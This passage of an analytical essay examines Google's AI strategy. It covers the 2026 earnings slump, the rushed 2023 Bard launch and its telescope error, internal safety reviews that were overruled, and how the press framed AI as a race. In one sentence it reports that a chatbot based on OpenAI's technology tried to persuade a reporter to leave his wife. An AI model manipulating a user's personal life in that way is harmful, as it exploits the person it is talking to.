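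AI explains only part of the slowdown. Schindler also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that, without currency effects, growth had slowed by three percentage points rather than five. They attributed about two of those three points to a tougher comparison, because search had also grown faster in the same quarter a year earlier. That leaves roughly one point for AI and everything else. The true effect of AI could be larger, since faster growth in queries should have raised revenue. The analysts said Google had indicated that the move to AI Overviews held revenue back slightly, and they thought the effect was probably bigger outside the United States.

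The stock market reacted far more strongly. On 29 October, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since trading began in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value. A broad market decline does not explain the fall, since four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to the Associated Press' *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

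AI spending was a second major worry. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $9.1 billion, and the company said its investment would "increase significantly" again in 2027. The Associated Press linked the fall in the shares to industry-wide doubts about whether such investments would pay off, at a time when borrowing had become expensive.

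Earnings were also well below forecasts, at $2.12 a share against about $3.01. Part of the shortfall was unrelated to Google's products. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reports that Alphabet recorded a loss of about $8.7 billion on its stakes in other companies, which it attributed to its investment in SpaceX. The cloud division more than doubled its revenue but still fell short of what some large investors had hoped for.

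It isn't possible to say how much each cause contributed to the 12.6% fall. Justin Post, one of the Bank of America analysts, cut his target for the share price from $430 to $380, citing the slowdown in "high-margin search growth", but still recommended buying the shares. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, called the fall an overreaction and told Marketplace that Google had always been good at working out how to make money from new capabilities.

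Some investors were already worried that AI would go further, with agents that browse and shop for people. Nick Jones, a BNP Paribas analyst, wrote that the results had probably revived fears about competition from ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent, MarketWatch reported. Awadallah had imagined a person who reads a perfect answer and ignores the ads, but when an agent does the shopping, a person may never see the page.

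## The Bard launch and the description of AI as a race

Google's first public answer to ChatGPT was Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Pichai announced it on 6 February 2023, and Google began giving the public access on 21 March. The Times had reported some of the planning in its January article on the founders' return.

### The green lane

In that article, which the Khaleej Times reprinted, Grant reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The products included a tool for creating and editing images, a YouTube feature that generates backgrounds, and programs that write and correct computer code.

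Grant drew on a slide presentation that also described the "Green Lane", a process under which the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical would approve AI projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. For the chatbot search demonstration, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation but did not expect to prevent them.

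Google had some reason to slow down. According to its own analysis, its tools for spotting hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content performed less well than OpenAI said its own tools did.

The Times first reported the green lane, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) credited the paper a week later. The Inquirer added accounts from six current and former employees of Google and Meta, who described pressure to move faster. One said that Meta employees had circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI.

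### The announcement and the telescope error

Pichai announced Bard on a Monday in a Google blog post, *An important next step on our AI journey*. Only "trusted testers" could use the chatbot at first, and the public would have to wait some weeks. Microsoft had an event planned for the next day, where it showed a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology built in.

John Gruber, who writes a technology blog, hesitated to call the announcement "playing catchup", since Google might have been well ahead and keeping quiet about it (Gruber, 2023). He then added an update telling Google to "ship a real product or shut up", complaining that it had announced a lot of AI in recent years without delivering it.

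A short animation promoting Google's Bard on Twitter contained a mistake. It showed a user asking which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's suggestions included the claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. According to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*, Reuters was the first to point out the error, just before Google gave a presentation in Paris on 8 February.

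Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, wiping out $100 billion in market value. The wrong answer was probably not the only cause. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, a Reuters report by Coulter and Bensinger, also attributed the fall to the Paris event, which "failed to dazzle". Google did not explain at the event how or when it would add Bard to its search engine, whereas Microsoft had already released its new Bing. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of the rigorous testing that was starting that week. The statement doesn't explain how a wrong answer got into Google's own advertisement.

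Some later articles misdate the episode. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, reported the fall in Alphabet's shares on 8 February, the day it happened. Six weeks later, Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, listed the telescope error among the mistakes of the public rollout, which had begun the day before the article appeared, and put the loss at $100 million instead of $100 billion.

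### Employees' complaints and the March release

CNBC, not the Times, first reported that Google employees were unhappy. On Memegen, an internal forum for jokes and complaints, they called the Bard announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", according to Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*. Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023) quoted a meme that read, "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us." Some of the anger was about the 12,000 layoffs in January, and at least one employee posted a meme criticising the layoffs and Bard in the same sentence.

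Executives took questions at a company-wide meeting on 2 March, and CNBC obtained the audio (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*). One employee called the first public demonstration "demoralizing", and another described Google's AI launch as a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed and said that Google spent more on AI research and development than any other company. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, said that Bard had not launched and was still in testing. Pichai said Google published the blog post early because the news could leak once the company had decided to let outsiders test Bard, and it wanted to describe the product first. He may well have meant it, but this does not explain why Google chose the day before Microsoft's event.

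Company leaders had asked all employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. By the time of the release, about 80,000 employees had tried it and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers, according to a memo from Pichai that Prakash quoted. Pichai also warned employees in the memo that "things will go wrong."

On 21 March Google opened a waiting list for Bard to people in the United States and Britain. Google's release post, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard an experiment, said that the length of conversations was limited, and included an example of a mistake, the wrong scientific name for a houseplant. The Times covered the release that day. According to a summary of the report by the reference publisher EBSCO, Google saw Bard as a partner to its search engine and would refine it after seeing how people used it.

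The first public version of Bard was so cautious that it was dull. An Associated Press reviewer, writing in Fortune (2023), found it "deliberately tame". The reviewer saw none of the disturbing behaviour that other reporters had encountered in chatbots based on OpenAI's technology, one of which had tried to persuade Roose to leave his wife.

### Was Bard rushed?

A product is rushed if the company skips or weakens checks it would otherwise have insisted on. Speed alone does not show this, since a company can also work faster by assigning more people. By this definition, the February announcement was rushed, because a simple check would have caught the telescope error, but the March release is harder to judge.

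Pichai defended it on Hard Fork ten days later. He said Google could have released some of its products earlier but had taken its time. Google had deliberately given Bard one of its smaller models, which he compared to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, because it did not want to release a stronger model before it could handle one well. He explained the green lane by saying that a large company creates bottlenecks when many parts of it move at once. Google was removing bureaucracy, he said, while its commitment to safety was "unwavering".

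His explanation of the smaller model is only partly convincing. In the February post, he had said that a smaller model needs less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback. Both reasons may be true. But he also told the podcast that Google would move Bard to more capable models "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the episode came out. If it did, the public had only the smaller model for less than two weeks.

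Google had waited, as its executives testified that autumn in the US government's antitrust trial against the company. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, said it had been "not quite yet responsible" to offer the technology to users because of concerns about factual accuracy and toxic language. In *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, Alba and Nylen (2023) report both this explanation and the Justice Department's theory that Google had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly and acted only when Microsoft did.

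Raghavan's explanation makes the timing of Bard harder to defend. Google had not solved the accuracy problem by March 2023, as it admitted in its release post. If inaccuracy was the reason for waiting, Google had decided to accept more of it, as the slides about "recalibrating" risk had foreshadowed. Google could reply that it had reduced the risk by limiting who could use Bard and for how long.

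### The reviewers who objected

The best evidence that Google weakened its checks comes from Grant and Weise's article of 7 April 2023, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. They relied on 15 current and former employees of the two companies and on internal documents.

Jen Gennai directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, which had already documented concerns that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block Bard's release because they believed the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards. Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process.

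Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether the release should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She disputed the charge that she softened the assessment, but she did not deny removing the recommendation, and in effect she explained why she did. Outsiders cannot tell whether the final document described the risks fairly without seeing both versions. But a review is a weak check if the reviewers may not recommend against a release, even if Gennai did add risks.

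After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker told the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council to speed up AI projects. The Times heard a recording in which Gennai recalled him saying, "This is the company priority." The quotation is second-hand, though Gennai was in the meeting and was speaking to her own staff. Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. Google told the paper that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these debates.

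Google had been stricter before. It announced Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported this earlier. The change in Google's standard is therefore fairly well documented. "Rushed" is also a fair description of the March release, although Google's limits on access reduced the harm a mistake could do.

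Much of what Grant and Weise report about Microsoft happened before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success cannot have caused it. In the spring of 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October Microsoft moved most members of an ethics team to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest, as the newsletter *Platformer* first reported. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of preparation had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

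### Who called it a race?

In its coverage of ChatGPT and Google, the Times first used "race" in a headline on 3 February 2023, for Roose's column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. It used the word again in headlines on Bard's release in March and on speed and caution in April, and used "arms race" again in the online headline of its December retrospective.

Roose's column backed the description of AI as a race with reporting that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because it feared a rival's launch. This was a race in a fairly strict sense, since one company sped up because of what it expected another to do. Google's reassignment of teams after ChatGPT's launch is a second example.

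Others also described AI as a race. "The race starts today," Nadella said at Microsoft's Bing event on 7 February, according to Semafor. The headline of Liedtke's *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (2023) described Google as scrambling to catch up with Microsoft "in the AI race". Two years later, Jay Parikh, who leads core AI work at Microsoft, still described his job in these terms. "It's all about speed," he said in Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025).

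On *Hard Fork*, Pichai said he was concerned by talk of a race and of being first, because AI could do serious harm as well as good. In May 2023 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", PYMNTS reported.

However, Pichai described something very like a race when Roose asked whether Google would join a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures had just called for. Roose suggested that Pichai could simply email his engineers. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said that a pause could not work without governments. Roose called this a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to slow down alone. Pichai's objection to the word "race" is best read as a statement of how he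 wanted companies to behave.

In its April article, the Times quoted an internal email it had seen, in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for moving quickly. Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, sometimes by only weeks.

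In their December 2023 retrospective, Weise and colleagues concluded that the companies had "shunted" safety worries aside, "at least for the moment", rather than ignored them. This is more careful than the headline's "arms race", and it fits the evidence about Bard, since Google's reviewers wrote their assessment and the company released the chatbot anyway.

### The criticism that the press repeated the companies' story

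In *Google is its own worst enemy*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues that the media, particularly in its coverage of Google, "quickly adopted" OpenAI's "mantra" that the world had changed. Google's share of the search market fell only from 92% in November 2022 to about 90% in April 2026, although commentators had said that ChatGPT endangered its search engine. In Marx's view, Google had hesitated to release chatbots because it feared bad publicity and the attention of regulators, and it felt free to release them once OpenAI had gone first.

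The market share figures support Marx on the threat to Google, although they cover only search engines and so leave out questions that people now take to ChatGPT. The charge that the Times repeated the companies' story is weaker for its reporting on speed. Grant and Weise relied heavily on employees who had objected, and on recordings and documents that the companies would not have chosen to publish. Those sources described a race, while the companies' spokespeople denied that it had made them careless. Marx's own account of how ChatGPT affected Google's restraint is also close to the Times's.

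Marx's criticism applies better to the word "race" in headlines. Readers who accept that there is a race may also accept that Google had no choice but to compete, a belief that helps Google justify overruling its reviewers. Google had more than nine-tenths of the search market, so it was hardly desperate. Its executives chose to hurry, and the April article makes that clearer than the headlines do.

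### Two studies of AI coverage

Researchers have studied news coverage of AI in this period more broadly. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They used a program to label each of the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kinds of situation it described, such as a statement, a warning or a risk, and compared how often each label occurred in the two periods.

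The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month to 842. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged AI itself to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

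The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, so the 18 sites do not include the Times. However, one of the example sentences in their data, from another outlet, repeats the Times's report that Pichai issued a "code red".

The second study, Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), does include the Times. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 newspapers from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each article, reduce it to a few keywords and judge whether the tone was negative, neutral or positive. North American articles more often had morals about caution, with keywords such as "risk" and "skepticism", and less often morals about progress or cooperation.

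Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI or just more negative in general. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But the North American figure was higher, at 41%, for a comparison set of 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. When they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Most of the caution therefore seems to go with general negativity. The comparison is imperfect because their published question about tone was how a story portrays AI, which is an odd thing to ask about an article on another subject.

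These results count somewhat against the idea that the press simply promoted AI, since much of the coverage was about its dangers. But an article can warn about a technology and still accept its makers' claims about how powerful it is. Piper and Pearman's sample included 721 AI articles from the Times, but they report no separate result for the newspaper. Neither study measured how often journalists described AI as a race or examined whether the coverage made companies hurry.

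### Was Google left behind?

Google was not seen as left behind for long. OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released its widely praised Gemini 3 model, though a few months later Google was worried about Anthropic. Google had released a public chatbot four months after OpenAI, and by Schillace's reasoning even a delay of a few weeks could have decided the race.
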